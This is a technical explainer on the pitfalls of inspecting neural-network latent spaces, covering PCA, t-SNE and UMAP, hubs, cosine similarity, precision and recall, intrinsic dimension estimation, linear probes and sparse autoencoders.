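Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the average latent, computes the covariance of every pair of coordinates, and finds the perpendicular axes along which the latents vary most. A plot shows each latent's position along the first two axes. No other projection onto a plane keeps more of the variance. A projection can shorten distances but never lengthen them, so latents far apart in the plot are also far apart in the latent space, but latents that overlap in the plot may not be close.

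A two-dimensional PCA plot shows a share (λ₁ + λ₂)/Σλᵢ of the total variance, where λ₁, …, λ_d are the variances along the principal axes, from largest to smallest. It shows the same share of the average squared distance between latents. A PCA plot is hard to interpret if this share is not reported.

A plot can still reveal clusters when it shows only a small share of the variance. Suppose 1,000 latents are drawn equally from two Gaussian clusters in 4,096 dimensions, with unit variance in every direction and centres 6 apart. By standard results on large random matrices, the first two principal components capture only about 0.6% of the variance, but the plot shows two groups whose centres are almost five within-cluster standard deviations apart.

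Large variance alone is also not a good reason to trust a component. In 1,000 samples of Gaussian noise in 4,096 dimensions, with variance 1 in every direction, the first component has a variance of about 9, because PCA picks the direction in which those samples happen to vary most. For n samples in d dimensions, the largest variance expected from such noise is about (1 + √(d/n))². The component that separates the two clusters has a variance of about 14.5, clearly above that level.

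### t-SNE and UMAP

t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding (t-SNE) gives up on most distances and tries to keep neighbours together. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out the procedure and its failures. For each latent xᵢ, the algorithm gives every other latent xⱼ an affinity

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖²/2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xₖ − xᵢ‖²/2σᵢ²).

t-SNE chooses the width σᵢ separately for each latent so that the affinities spread over the same effective number of neighbours, called the perplexity, which the researcher sets. Averaging the affinities from i to j and from j to i gives one affinity pᵢⱼ per pair. For the points yᵢ in the plane, the affinity qᵢⱼ is proportional to 1/(1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²), and the algorithm moves the points to reduce Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ).

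UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) works similarly. It links each latent to its nearest neighbours, with a weight of 1 for the closest and lower weights for those further away. It then arranges the points in the plane so that weights computed from their distances there match the original weights, which pulls linked points together and pushes the others apart.

Because of these formulas, the sizes of clusters and the gaps between them mean little in these pictures. If one cluster is ten times as wide as another, its σᵢ are also ten times as large, so the affinities inside the two clusters are the same and both appear at about the same size. Pairs of points from different clusters have affinities near zero whether the clusters are close or very far apart, so the width of a gap in the picture does not measure distance in the latent space.

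Adding a constant C to every squared distance also leaves the fraction unchanged, because it multiplies the top and bottom by the same factor, exp(−C/2σᵢ²). Bergam and colleagues use this fact to construct impostor data. They measure clusters by the silhouette score, which compares a point's average distance to its own cluster with that to the nearest other cluster. A score of 0 means no separation, and the maximum is 1. They prove that a t-SNE picture with a score of 1 can come from data with any positive score. Their impostor for a data set of 2,638 cells, each with 50 coordinates, produced practically the same picture as the original, although its clusters were much less separated.

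They also took 200 points that were all exactly 1 apart, and so had no clusters, and changed the squared distances by at most about 1%. Different changes made t-SNE produce completely different plots. Latents in thousands of dimensions can be nearly equidistant too.

A picture that exaggerates the separation between clusters can still reflect real groups. Giving each latent its own extra coordinate, set to zero for all the others, can add a constant to every squared distance. This leaves the original coordinates intact, so a linear probe can separate the impostor's clusters as well as before. The two Gaussian clusters with centres 6 apart have a silhouette score of only about 0.002, yet a single cut separates them almost perfectly. A picture of them as two islands would show the right groups despite misrepresenting the distances. Bergam and colleagues note that ignoring a constant may help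 to filter out high-dimensional noise.

These plots are therefore least reliable for showing how strong a cluster is. This weakens Prieto and colleagues' comparison of word clusters at different widths, which relied on UMAP plots.

Adding a single point can hide the clusters in a t-SNE picture. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both clusters. When they added one point at the mean, the clusters disappeared, while the PCA plot hardly changed. Gaussian samples in 2,000 dimensions are about 63 (√4,000) from one another but only about 45 (√2,000) from their mean, so the added point became the nearest neighbour of most of the others. For 2,225 BBC news articles that a language model had turned into vectors of 1,024 numbers, adding 220 such points could halve the picture's silhouette score.

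By contrast, t-SNE tends to hide real outliers. A latent's affinities must add up to 1 however remote it is, so the algorithm places it near other latents. Adding 1,100 distant outliers to the news articles left the clusters intact. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds in with the rest, whereas PCA kept most of them apart. UMAP reacted less to a single added point but was also highly unstable on nearly equidistant data.

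### Nearest neighbours and hubs

Researchers can also inspect latents without plotting them, by listing each latent's k nearest neighbours in the full space. A latent's k-occurrence is the number of other latents' lists that include it. The average k-occurrence is always k, but in high dimensions a few latents, called hubs, can appear in many lists while most appear in almost none.

By the cosine rule, the squared distance between a query y and a candidate neighbour x is ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2x·y. The ‖y‖² term is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the ranking. For standard Gaussian latents in 4,096 dimensions, ‖x‖² has a standard deviation of about 90 and 2x·y one of about 128. A third of the variance in squared distance therefore comes from the candidate's own norm, which doesn't depend on the query. Among 10,000 such latents, one with a norm of 61.9 appears in roughly 480 lists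 of ten neighbours, while one with the average norm of 64 appears in fewer than one on average.

*High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) warns that hubs can cause systems that look up passages for a language model to return the same passages for many queries, even when those passages are only weakly related to the queries. The paper overstates the role of dimension when it describes hubs as a consequence of high dimension whatever the distribution. If latents are spread evenly over a sphere, none is closer to the mean than the others, and hubs of this kind don't arise.

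Some hubs also carry information. In *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs*, Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025) studied five language models on sets of 50,000 short contexts. They defined each context's neighbours as the ten tokens to which the model gave the highest probability of coming next. In every model, at least one token was a neighbour of more than 10,000 contexts. These hubs were frequent tokens such as "the" and the comma. On one collection of texts, Pythia-6.9B was right 39% of the time when it predicted a hub and 28% of the time when it predicted another token.

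When Nielsen and colleagues compared activations with one another, or vocabulary vectors with one another, they generally found hubs that were only a nuisance. They recommend correcting for hubs in these comparisons. One common correction, local scaling, divides the distance between two latents by their typical distance to their own neighbours.

### Cosines, centring and dominant coordinates

Ranking neighbours by cosine is the same as ranking them by distance after rescaling every latent to length 1. The rescaling removes differences in norm, so it also removes the hubs in the Gaussian example. But cosines measure angles at the origin, and trained latents aren't spread evenly around the origin.

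Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, ran 10,000 prompts through three models with 4,096 coordinates per layer and computed the average cosine between the prompts' last-token activations. It was about 0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and about 0.8 in Pythia-6.9B. Cosines between random directions in a space of this dimension average zero, with a spread of 0.016.

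For latents of length 1, the average cosine almost equals the squared length of the average latent. In Pythia, an average cosine of 0.8 means the rescaled activations share an offset twice as long as their typical distance from it. One therefore cannot tell from a cosine of 0.8 between two of these activations whether their prompts are related.

Centring, which means subtracting the average latent, removes this offset. It also removes a source of hubs, because latents that point slightly more along the offset have higher cosines with all the others. If the offset is as long as the typical distance between a latent and the average, about a quarter of the variance in cosines with a given query comes from the candidate latent alone. Centring doesn't change Euclidean distances, because it shifts all latents equally.

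Centring doesn't remove the effect on cosines of a coordinate that varies far more than the others. Suppose one coordinate is either +64 or −64, equally often, and the other 4,095 have variance 1. Two latents have a cosine of about 0.5 if they agree in that coordinate and about −0.5 if they disagree. The other coordinates together typically change the cosine by less than 0.01. A researcher can detect the problem by recomputing the cosines without the few most variable coordinates, or remove it by rescaling the axes to equal variance (whitening).

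### Precision and recall

Neighbours can also be used to measure whether two sets of latents occupy the same region, but high dimension can reverse the conclusion. Developers of image generators want to know whether the generated images are realistic and whether they cover the variety of real ones. A common method passes real and generated images through an image classifier and compares their latents. It draws a ball around each real latent, just large enough to reach its kth nearest real neighbour, and treats the union of the balls as the region of real images. Precision, which measures realism, is the share of generated latents inside this region. Recall, which measures variety, is the share of real latents inside balls drawn the same way around the generated latents.

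Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed (2023), in *Emergent Asymmetry of Precision and Recall for Measuring Fidelity and Diversity*, tested these precision and recall measures by placing the real latents on a sphere of radius 1 and the generated ones on a sphere with the same centre but a different radius. Both measures should peak when the radii match and fall as the generated sphere grows or shrinks, and in low dimensions they do. In high dimensions, precision approaches 1 whenever the generated sphere is smaller than the real one and 0 whenever it is larger, and recall does the reverse.

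Near-orthogonality explains the result. Two real latents are usually about √2, or 1.41, apart. With 10,000 of them in 4,096 dimensions, the fifth-nearest neighbour is about 1.38 away, so the radius of every ball is almost as large as the typical distance. A generated latent at radius 0.5 is about √(1 + 0.25) = 1.12 from every real latent and falls inside every ball. At radius 1.1 the distance is about 1.49, and the latent typically falls outside them all. A generator that produced only the centre of the sphere, where there are no real latents, would get perfect precision.

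Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed prove that the limits hold when the number of samples grows more slowly than exponentially with the dimension, which covers every practical case. Their proof concerns spheres, so they also tested photographs of faces (CelebA) and small everyday images (CIFAR-10) by changing the contrast. Washed-out copies with 40% of the normal contrast had higher precision than unaltered copies. Overexposed copies with twice the normal contrast had higher recall than the washed-out ones, though both sets contained the same variety of pictures.

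To correct this, they compute each measure again with the balls around the other set, which produces the opposite error, and keep the smaller value. For recall, the second version is the share of real latents whose ball contains a generated latent. Naeem and colleagues had already proposed this version in 2020 as Coverage, together with Density, which counts how many balls around real latents contain each generated latent. Keeping the smaller value made the scores much more symmetric, though not perfectly so for the contrast test.

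No measure has clearly replaced the original pair. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) proposes revised versions because a few generated latents lying in many overlapping balls can produce high Coverage without matching the density of the real data. *Position* (2025) ran simple tests with known answers on the existing measures and found that each failed many of the tests. *CADMA* (2026) argues that measures of this kind can assign high recall to a generator that covers the data poorly.

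### Estimating intrinsic dimension

The two-nearest-neighbour estimator, TwoNN, uses only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each latent to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. Suppose the latents near a given one are scattered at random, with constant density ρ, over a surface of dimension D. A ball of radius r on this surface has volume ωr^D, where ω is a constant. The volume out to the first neighbour is ωr₁^D, and the extra volume out to the second is ω(r₂^D − r₁^D). These two volumes are then independent, and each follows an exponential distribution with rate ρ.

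Let R be the second volume divided by the first. As *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026) derives, R has probability density 1/(1 + R)², so it exceeds t with probability 1/(1 + t). Both ρ and ω have cancelled. In terms of the ratio μ = r₂/r₁, R equals μ^D − 1, which gives

P(μ > m) = 1/(1 + m^D − 1) = m^(−D).

The logarithm of this probability is −D ln m. The estimator therefore computes the ratio μ for every latent, plots the negative logarithm of the share of ratios above m against ln m, and takes the slope as D. It can also estimate D by dividing the number of latents by the sum of their ln μ. Two other common estimators, MLE and Gride, use more distant neighbours but make the same assumption of constant density.

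In high dimensions the ratios are very close to 1. Half of them exceed 1.41 on a surface of dimension 2, 1.035 at dimension 20 and only 1.0007 at dimension 1,000. The neighbours are also far away, so the density is no longer constant out to the second neighbour. This makes the estimates too low, and Schulte and Rügamer show that the error grows drastically with the true dimension. By a rough calculation, 1,800 samples of Gaussian noise in 768 dimensions would give an estimate of about 150.

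*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) estimated the dimension of activations in six small models from about 1,800 activations per layer.

| Model | Coordinates | Highest TwoNN value | Highest MLE value | Final layer, MLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 19.2 | 23.1 | 11.2 |
| OPT-125M | 768 | 19.5 | 25.0 | 15.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 21.7 | 27.0 | 17.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 20.2 | 27.0 | 14.7 |
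| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 20.9 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 14.1 |

The peak TwoNN estimates are 1 to 3% of the width and far below the roughly 150 that noise would give, so the activations are certainly not spread evenly through the space. This doesn't prove that they lie on a curved 20-dimensional surface, since a flat cloud with most of its variance along a few axes would also give a low estimate.

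In all six models the estimated dimension rises through the early layers, peaks in the middle and then falls. *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports a similar profile in other models, with a later peak, and finds that the profile appears early in training. Mabrok interprets the profile as a surface that gains dimensions and then loses them.

Schulte and Rügamer prove that a Lipschitz layer cannot raise the intrinsic dimension of the latents passing through it. Nearly every layer of a network is Lipschitz with some constant L, so all latents within r of a given one end up within Lr of its image. The probability mass near a point therefore cannot fall faster as r shrinks than it did before the layer, and the intrinsic dimension is the rate of this fall in the limit of small r. For language models the true intrinsic dimension is zero, because a finite vocabulary produces only a countable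 set of activations.

The theorem rules out the literal interpretation but not a weaker one. It concerns infinitely small distances, whereas an estimator works at the distance between actual neighbours. At that scale, a long, very thin ribbon looks one-dimensional. A layer that widens the ribbon will make it look two-dimensional, although its dimension was already 2.

Schulte and Rügamer's measurements are consistent with this. In the early layers of their three models, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which moved their ratios towards 1 and raised the estimates. The profile of the estimates across layers also closely matched that of the entropy of the variances along the principal axes, which is high when variance is spread over many axes. The estimates therefore seem to track the effective dimension of the cloud more than the dimension of any surface.

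### Whether token neighbourhoods are smooth

All these estimators return a number even if the latents don't lie on a smooth surface, or manifold. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, tested whether the token embeddings of four language models lie on one. Their null hypothesis is that the embeddings around a given token lie on a manifold without sharp curves.

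On a surface of dimension D, the number of tokens within distance r grows like r^D, so plotting the logarithm of that number against the logarithm of r gives a straight line with slope D. A significant change of slope at short range is evidence that the tokens don't lie on a manifold. The test also covers a looser null hypothesis, a fibre bundle, which allows the surface some thickness. A cable, for example, looks three-dimensional up close and one-dimensional from further away. Under this hypothesis the slope may fall as r grows, but a significant rise is evidence against it. Robinson and colleagues set the significance level at one in a thousand.

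| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejected | Fibre bundle rejected, smaller radii | Fibre bundle rejected, larger radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 | 7 |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 | 2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 0 |

About one token in a thousand fails the test. A manifold has to be smooth everywhere, so these few failures are enough to reject the claim that a whole vocabulary lies on one gently curved surface. They don't show that most neighbourhoods are irregular, and a token that passes the test may still have an irregular neighbourhood.

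The counts depend heavily on the correction for multiple tests. Without it, chance would produce about 50 rejections for GPT-2 and 32 for Mistral, close to the numbers in the table. Robinson and colleagues state that their p-values account for multiple testing, and the smallest p-value for each model is below one in a million.

They also point to the estimated dimension, which varies too much between tokens for them all to lie on a single manifold. At small radii, the estimates for the middle half of Mistral's tokens range from 9 to 220. However, estimates from so few neighbours are noisy, and for Llemma all three quartiles are exactly 4,096, the model's full width, which looks more like an upper limit on the estimate than a measurement.

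A rejection can also mean strong curvature rather than a break in the surface, because Robinson and colleagues chose the range of radii by inspecting a sample of plots. The irregular tokens were mostly word beginnings and fragments, and a few were words with several uses, such as "affect" and "monitor". Robinson and colleagues predict from their theory that prompts containing such tokens will get less stable answers. The test covers only the embedding table, so smoother structure could still appear in later layers.

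Most of the errors in this group of instruments have a cheap check.

| Instrument | Assumption | Typical error | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA plot | The concept varies along the widest axes | Groups overlap, or a noise axis looks important | Report the share of variance and compare with noise |
| t-SNE or UMAP plot | Only close neighbours matter | Sizes, gaps and outliers mislead | Measure the separation in the full space |
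| Nearest neighbours | A short distance means similarity | Hubs fill the lists | Count how often each latent appears |
| Cosine similarity | Latents surround the origin evenly | An offset or one coordinate sets the value | Centre, then drop the most variable coordinates |
| Precision and recall | Balls around samples cover only the data's region | Latents inside a shell count as real | Compute with balls around each set |
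| Dimension estimator | Density is constant out to the neighbours used | The value is too low | Repeat on noise with the same number of points |
| Token-neighbourhood test | Curvature is gentle at the radii used | A sharp bend looks like a break | Repeat with smaller radii |

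## Inspection by probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe uses labelled examples to find a vector for a particular concept, whereas plots, neighbour lists and dimension estimates only describe the cloud of latents. A researcher without a list of concepts can instead train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which produces thousands of candidate directions from unlabelled activations. Both methods return vectors for any data, and in high dimensions those vectors can easily fit the data.

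### Linear probes and their controls

To train a probe for "is in French", a researcher records the activation h of one layer for many texts and labels each text as French or not. The probe computes a score s = b·h + c, where b is the probe vector and c a constant, and converts it into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) that the text is French. Training adjusts b and c to minimise the average of −ln p over the French texts and −ln(1 − p) over the others. If a flat cut separates the two groups perfectly, doubling the b and c that define it always lowers this loss, so researchers usually add a penalty on the length of b.

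A perfect fit to the training texts means little in a space of thousands of dimensions. Appending a 1 to each of N activations with d coordinates gives vectors in d + 1 dimensions. If N is at most d + 1, these vectors are almost always linearly independent, so the equations b·hᵢ + c = yᵢ have a solution for any values yᵢ. With 4,096 coordinates, a probe can therefore separate 4,097 texts under any labelling, even one chosen by coin tosses. Under a formula Thomas Cover published in 1965, a probe can separate 8,194 texts for exactly half of all possible labellings, and 9,000 texts for fewer than one in 10¹⁶.

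Researchers therefore measure accuracy on texts the probe has not seen, where a probe trained on coin-toss labels scores about 50%. With 100 test texts, the standard deviation of this score is 5 percentage points, so the best of 40 unrelated and useless probes will usually reach about 61%.

A probe for parts of speech could do well on new texts by memorising which words are nouns, if those texts contain the same words as the old ones, because an activation carries the identity of its word. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to detect this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, the same in every sentence, and trained a probe to predict it. A probe can predict these labels in new sentences only by memorising the label of each word. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Linear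 probes were more selective than larger non-linear ones, which did little better on the real task but much better on the control task.

Linear probes can memorise too. If all activations for a word were identical, then by the equations above, a probe in 4,096 dimensions could learn random labels for 4,097 words. A control task also can't show that a label coincides with something else. If all the French texts are news reports and the others are forum posts, a probe that detects news will score as well as one that detects French, and only testing on texts from other sources will reveal the difference.

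### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder that share a dictionary of m entries. For an activation h, the encoder gives each entry a reading

zᵢ = ReLU(bᵢ·h + cᵢ),

where bᵢ is the entry's encoder vector, cᵢ is a constant and the value in brackets is the entry's score. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as ĥ = Σ zᵢaᵢ, usually plus a constant vector, where aᵢ is the entry's direction and has length 1. Training adjusts the vectors and constants to minimise the average of

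‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

over millions of activations. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction and the second makes most readings zero. The number λ sets the balance between them. In a Top-K SAE, the encoder keeps only the k largest readings, and the loss has no second term.

For example, in the tiny model with cats, happiness and French, the dictionary has the directions a_cat = (1, 0), a_happy = (0.6, 0.8) and a_French = (0, 1), and the activation is (2.6, 0.8). With encoder vectors (1, −0.75), (0, 1.25) and (−1.33, 1) and no constants, the scores are 2, 1 and about −2.67. The ReLU turns the last score into 0, and the decoder returns 2a_cat + a_happy = (2.6, 0.8), which is exactly the original activation.

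Another decomposition, 2.6a_cat + 0.8a_French, is also exact. Its readings add up to 3.4 instead of 3, so with λ = 0.1 its loss is 0.34 instead of 0.30. Only the sparsity penalty, not the activation itself, favors reading the text as happy rather than French. The penalty also shrinks the readings, because values of 1.97 and 0.97 give a slightly lower loss than the correct 2 and 1. Interference remains, because the same encoder gives a French text at (0, 1) a reading of 1.25 for "happy" as well as 1 for "French".

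Real dictionaries are much larger. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* uses SAEs with 32,768 or 65,536 entries for Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations have 4,096 coordinates. Depending on the setting, 64, 128 or 256 entries can be active at once. The researcher chooses both the dictionary size and this limit, so neither is an estimate of how many concepts the model has.

### The regions that an encoder can mark out

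A ReLU entry is active on one side of a flat cut through the latent space, where bᵢ·h + cᵢ is positive. In a Top-K SAE, an entry must also be among the K largest, so the region where it is active depends on the other entries and can consist of several pieces. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur et al., 2025) describes a duality between SAE design and concept geometry. Each encoder's design includes an assumption about the shape of the regions that concepts occupy, and the encoder recovers only concepts that fit it. ReLU encoders are suited to concepts separated by flat cuts, and Top-K encoders to concepts separated by angle. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* maps the space around the days of the week and shows these different boundaries for SAEs trained on the same activations.

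*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2026) works out which concepts a ReLU dictionary can represent. It defines a concept as a set of inputs and uses the set's convex hull, the smallest convex region containing it. One dictionary entry can pick out a concept exactly if the concept's hull does not touch the hull of all other inputs. Several entries can do so together, with the concept counted as present only when all of them are active, if its hull contains no other inputs and none come arbitrarily close to it. For example, a cluster in a plane surrounded by other clusters needs several entries.

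They then scored trained dictionaries by F1, which is 1 if the active inputs are exactly the concept's members and falls with each missed or extra input.

| Concept | Coordinates | SAE | F1, one entry | F1, several entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrounded cluster | 2 | ReLU | 0.41 | 0.89 (seven) |
| Surrounded cluster | 2 | Top-K | 0.44 | 0.96 (three) |
| Photographs of tench | 768 | ReLU | 0.45 | 0.77 (five) |
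| One-star reviews | 1,536 | ReLU | 0.54 | 0.59 (three) |

The most informative case is the tench, a fish, which Zhang and colleagues chose from ten image classes because a linear classifier made the fewest errors separating it from the rest. Although a linear boundary separates tench well, a single entry of this dictionary scored only 0.45. The dictionary was trained for reconstruction, and representing that boundary need not improve reconstruction. A concept's absence from a dictionary is therefore weak evidence about the model's geometry.

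The entries of SAEs trained on a language model also differ from human concepts. Zhang and colleagues examined 36 SAEs of Gemma-2-2B on 168,964 tokens labelled by first letter. For each letter, they chose the most selective entry that was active on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter. Only 5% of these entries matched their letter. The entry for "b", for instance, was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", as if it detected a "b" somewhere near the start.

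The dictionaries did worse on nested concepts, such as words that begin with "st", which all begin with "s". Of 58,104 nested pairs, only 0.8% had entries nested in the same way. In one dictionary, the entry for "s" missed 682 tokens, and an entry for the fragment "st" was active on 306 of them. Researchers call this feature absorption and usually explain it as a specific concept taking over from a general one. Because the "st" entry was also active on "estanding", Zhang and colleagues interpret this case as an overlap between two of the model's own concepts.

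Encoders can also create a hierarchy where the data have none. In one test, the data were overlapping clusters in a plane, and no label was more general than another. Yet the regions for inner clusters covered 92 to 95% of their outer neighbours, while the regions for outer clusters covered only 70 to 73% of their inner neighbours. This difference came from the clusters' positions, but a researcher who read the dictionary as a hierarchy would have concluded that the inner clusters were more general categories.

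### Differences between training runs

An SAE's dictionary depends on the random weights from which training starts. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that SAEs with about 131,000 entries, trained on the same activations of Llama 3 8B from different random starts, shared about 30% of their entries. Peng and colleagues' figure of 26 to 59% for dictionaries from different collections of text is therefore hard to attribute to the texts alone.

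Restricting dictionaries can make them more repeatable. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE with 32,000 entries on DINOv2, a model that analyses images. They required every entry to be a weighted average of real activations, using positive weights. With only eight entries active at a time, the SAE explained more than 88% of the variance. However, agreement between restricted dictionaries shows only that the restriction reduces chance variation, not that the entries are concepts the model uses.

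Dictionaries may capture the same larger structures even when their entries differ. If a concept lies on a circle, seven entries can cover it wherever the first one falls, so two runs may place them differently. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* compares several SAE designs and finds little similarity between their directions but strong similarity between their codes for points on a given manifold. Part of the similarity between codes is unavoidable, because all the SAEs received the same points and any SAE that reconstructs points accurately must preserve their arrangement.

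### Whether SAEs capture concept manifolds

The same paper, written mainly at the interpretability company Goodfire, gives the most complete account of how SAEs represent curved concepts. Its theory replaces the weighted sum of directions with a sum of points, one from each concept manifold active in the text. Each manifold lies in a flat subspace of k dimensions, where k is 2 for a circle.

An SAE captures a manifold if the same k dictionary entries reconstruct every point on it to within a small error. The central theorem is that an ideal sparse decoder captures the manifold if some k entries span the manifold's subspace, the cosine between any two entries in the dictionary is below 1/(2k − 1) in absolute value, and the reconstruction error is small. The cosine limit is 0.33 for k = 2 and 0.14 for k = 4.

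The proof allows negative readings, which a ReLU cannot produce. With non-negative readings, two entries can represent only the points in a wedge narrower than half the plane, so a circle centred on the origin needs at least three entries. Even if training goes perfectly, the sparsest code uses only one or two of those three at each point, and which ones it uses changes around the circle.

An SAE with more than k entries available can tile a manifold by using different entries for different stretches. The paper distinguishes two forms of tiling. In shattering, each stretch has its own entry, and neighbouring entries are rarely active together. In dilution, many overlapping entries are active at every point, and no small group of entries accounts for the whole manifold.

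To see which outcome training produces, the researchers built data from 48 known manifolds in 128 dimensions, including circles, spheres, tori and helices. Each example was the sum of points from four manifolds. They trained Top-K SAEs with 512 entries, of which between 3 and 25 were active at once. Capture was best with about four active entries, while shattering occurred with fewer and dilution with more. This optimum is puzzling because four of these manifolds together span about ten dimensions, so four entries cannot fully reconstruct them. Clear groups of entries, one for each manifold, appeared with 8 to 16 active entries, which is closer to what the theory would suggest.

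They next trained five kinds of SAE on activations from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B for 500 million tokens of text. Besides the ReLU and Top-K designs, they used BatchTopK, which keeps the largest readings over a whole batch of activations; JumpReLU, which zeroes readings below a learned threshold; and Matryoshka, which trains smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one. The test manifolds came from sentences that varied one property, such as "They are {age} years old", and covered colours, temperatures, ages, places, days, years, formality, sentence length and political bias.

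For each manifold, the researchers added the most useful entries one at a time and measured how much of the variance they explained. Averaged over manifolds and SAE designs, this share kept rising well past k entries before it levelled off, so they concluded that current SAEs dilute manifolds rather than capture them. In the code for years, for example, some entries respond to the last digit and are active once every ten years, while others indicate the decade, and both kinds are needed to identify a year.

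The conclusion is less convincing for the days of the week, where individual entries activate most strongly for particular days. If Gupta and colleagues are right that Llama treats the days as seven separate states, then having one entry per day describes them correctly rather than breaking up a circle.

The angles between entries' directions are a poor guide to which entries belong to the same manifold. The researchers took three entries each for colours, days and temperatures and tested five measures of similarity. Cosines between directions did not recover the three groups. Two measures of joint activity worked best. One was the probability that an entry is active given that another is. The other came from an Ising model, a method from physics that estimates how strongly two entries are coupled after accounting for all the others. Applied to a whole dictionary, the Ising method recovered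 groups for temperature, colours and political bias, as well as an unexpected group that tracks measurement error in scientific writing. Nine hand-picked entries are a small test, but the theory predicts the result, since entries that span a plane together may well be perpendicular.

### Limits on larger dictionaries

If dictionaries fragment manifolds, curved layers should be harder to reconstruct. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, tested this on 844 published SAEs covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They started from a formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to a single layer of GPT-4, in which the reconstruction error for n entries, k of them active, is

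L(n, k) = A(k) n^(−α(k)) + B(k).

The exponent α describes how quickly the error falls as the dictionary grows, and B is the error that remains however large the dictionary is. Zaher and colleagues fitted the formula separately for each layer and compared the exponents with four properties of the layer's activations: intrinsic dimension, curvature, how fast the surface turns between neighbouring points, and how much the intrinsic dimension varies from place to place.

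These properties predicted α in both models, including variation that layer depth could not reliably explain. In 150 artificial manifolds, where the researchers could vary dimension and curvature independently, intrinsic dimension controlled how fast the error fell, and curvature controlled how much error remained at the largest size.

A simple calculation makes both effects plausible. If n flat patches cover a surface of intrinsic dimension D, their spacing is proportional to n^(−1/D). A curved surface deviates from a flat patch by an amount proportional to the curvature κ times the square of the spacing, so the squared error is proportional to κ²n^(−4/D). Doubling the dictionary size cuts the error by 75% on a two-dimensional surface but by only 13% on a twenty-dimensional one.

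In this calculation, however, curvature multiplies the error but doesn't create a floor, because enough patches would remove the error. Over a limited range of dictionary sizes, a slow decline in error is hard to tell apart from a true wall. Only two sizes were available at every layer, too few to separate α from B, so Zaher and colleagues set B to zero when comparing layers. They could estimate the floor at only six layers per model, where it increased with dimension and curvature as they predicted. The intrinsic dimensions come from the TwoNN estimator, which may partly track how the variance is spread over axes. The evidence for a link between a layer's geometry and its SAE errors is therefore stronger than the evidence for a wall.

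### Interference that angles do not reveal

A large cosine between two dictionary entries matters only if they are active together. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, build this into a measure. The squared length of a reconstruction is

‖Σ zᵢaᵢ‖² = Σᵢ zᵢ² + 2 Σ_{i<j} (aᵢ·aⱼ) zᵢzⱼ,

and they define the effective interference of a pair as the average of (aᵢ·aⱼ)zᵢzⱼ over the data. It is the product of the pair's cosine, the share of inputs on which both are active, and the average product of their readings when they are. Two entries with a cosine of 0.5 that never occur together have an effective interference of zero. A pair with a cosine of only 0.1, active together on a tenth of inputs with an average product of 4, has one of 0.04.

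Costa and Tolooshams trained SAEs with 16,384 dictionary entries on Pythia-160M. During training, the overall overlap between directions grew, making the dictionary less orthogonal, but effective interference, the overlap that matters, fell from an early peak.

The encoder's design influenced which overlaps remained. If each entry uses its own direction as its encoder vector, with no constant, its readings are correct in general only if it is orthogonal to the entries active with it. In SAEs of this kind, entries that were often active together had cosines near or below zero. When the encoder vectors were free to differ from the entries' directions, many such pairs had positive cosines, but the encoder vector of one entry stayed nearly orthogonal to the direction of the other. Garg and colleagues had constructed this arrangement by hand, and here training produced it. In these SAEs, interaction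 terms, summed by absolute value, made up 40 to 50% of the squared length of the reconstruction.

These SAEs all described the same activations, so the angle between two related concepts in a dictionary depends partly on the dictionary's design. Positive interference is a limited measure because it makes a reconstruction longer but not necessarily more accurate, and because it describes interactions between dictionary entries, which may not be the model's concepts.

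### Quadratic readings and groups of entries

*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) offers an alternative that changes the shape of the regions. It replaces the inner product with a quadratic reading hᵀWh, where W is a symmetric matrix. In the simplest case this is (w·h)², which is large on both sides of a plane through the origin. Adding two such squares gives a reading that is constant on ellipses in the plane spanned by the two vectors, so a single entry can represent a circle. Quadratic readings can also separate two clusters that share a centre but differ in width, which no linear probe can do reliably.

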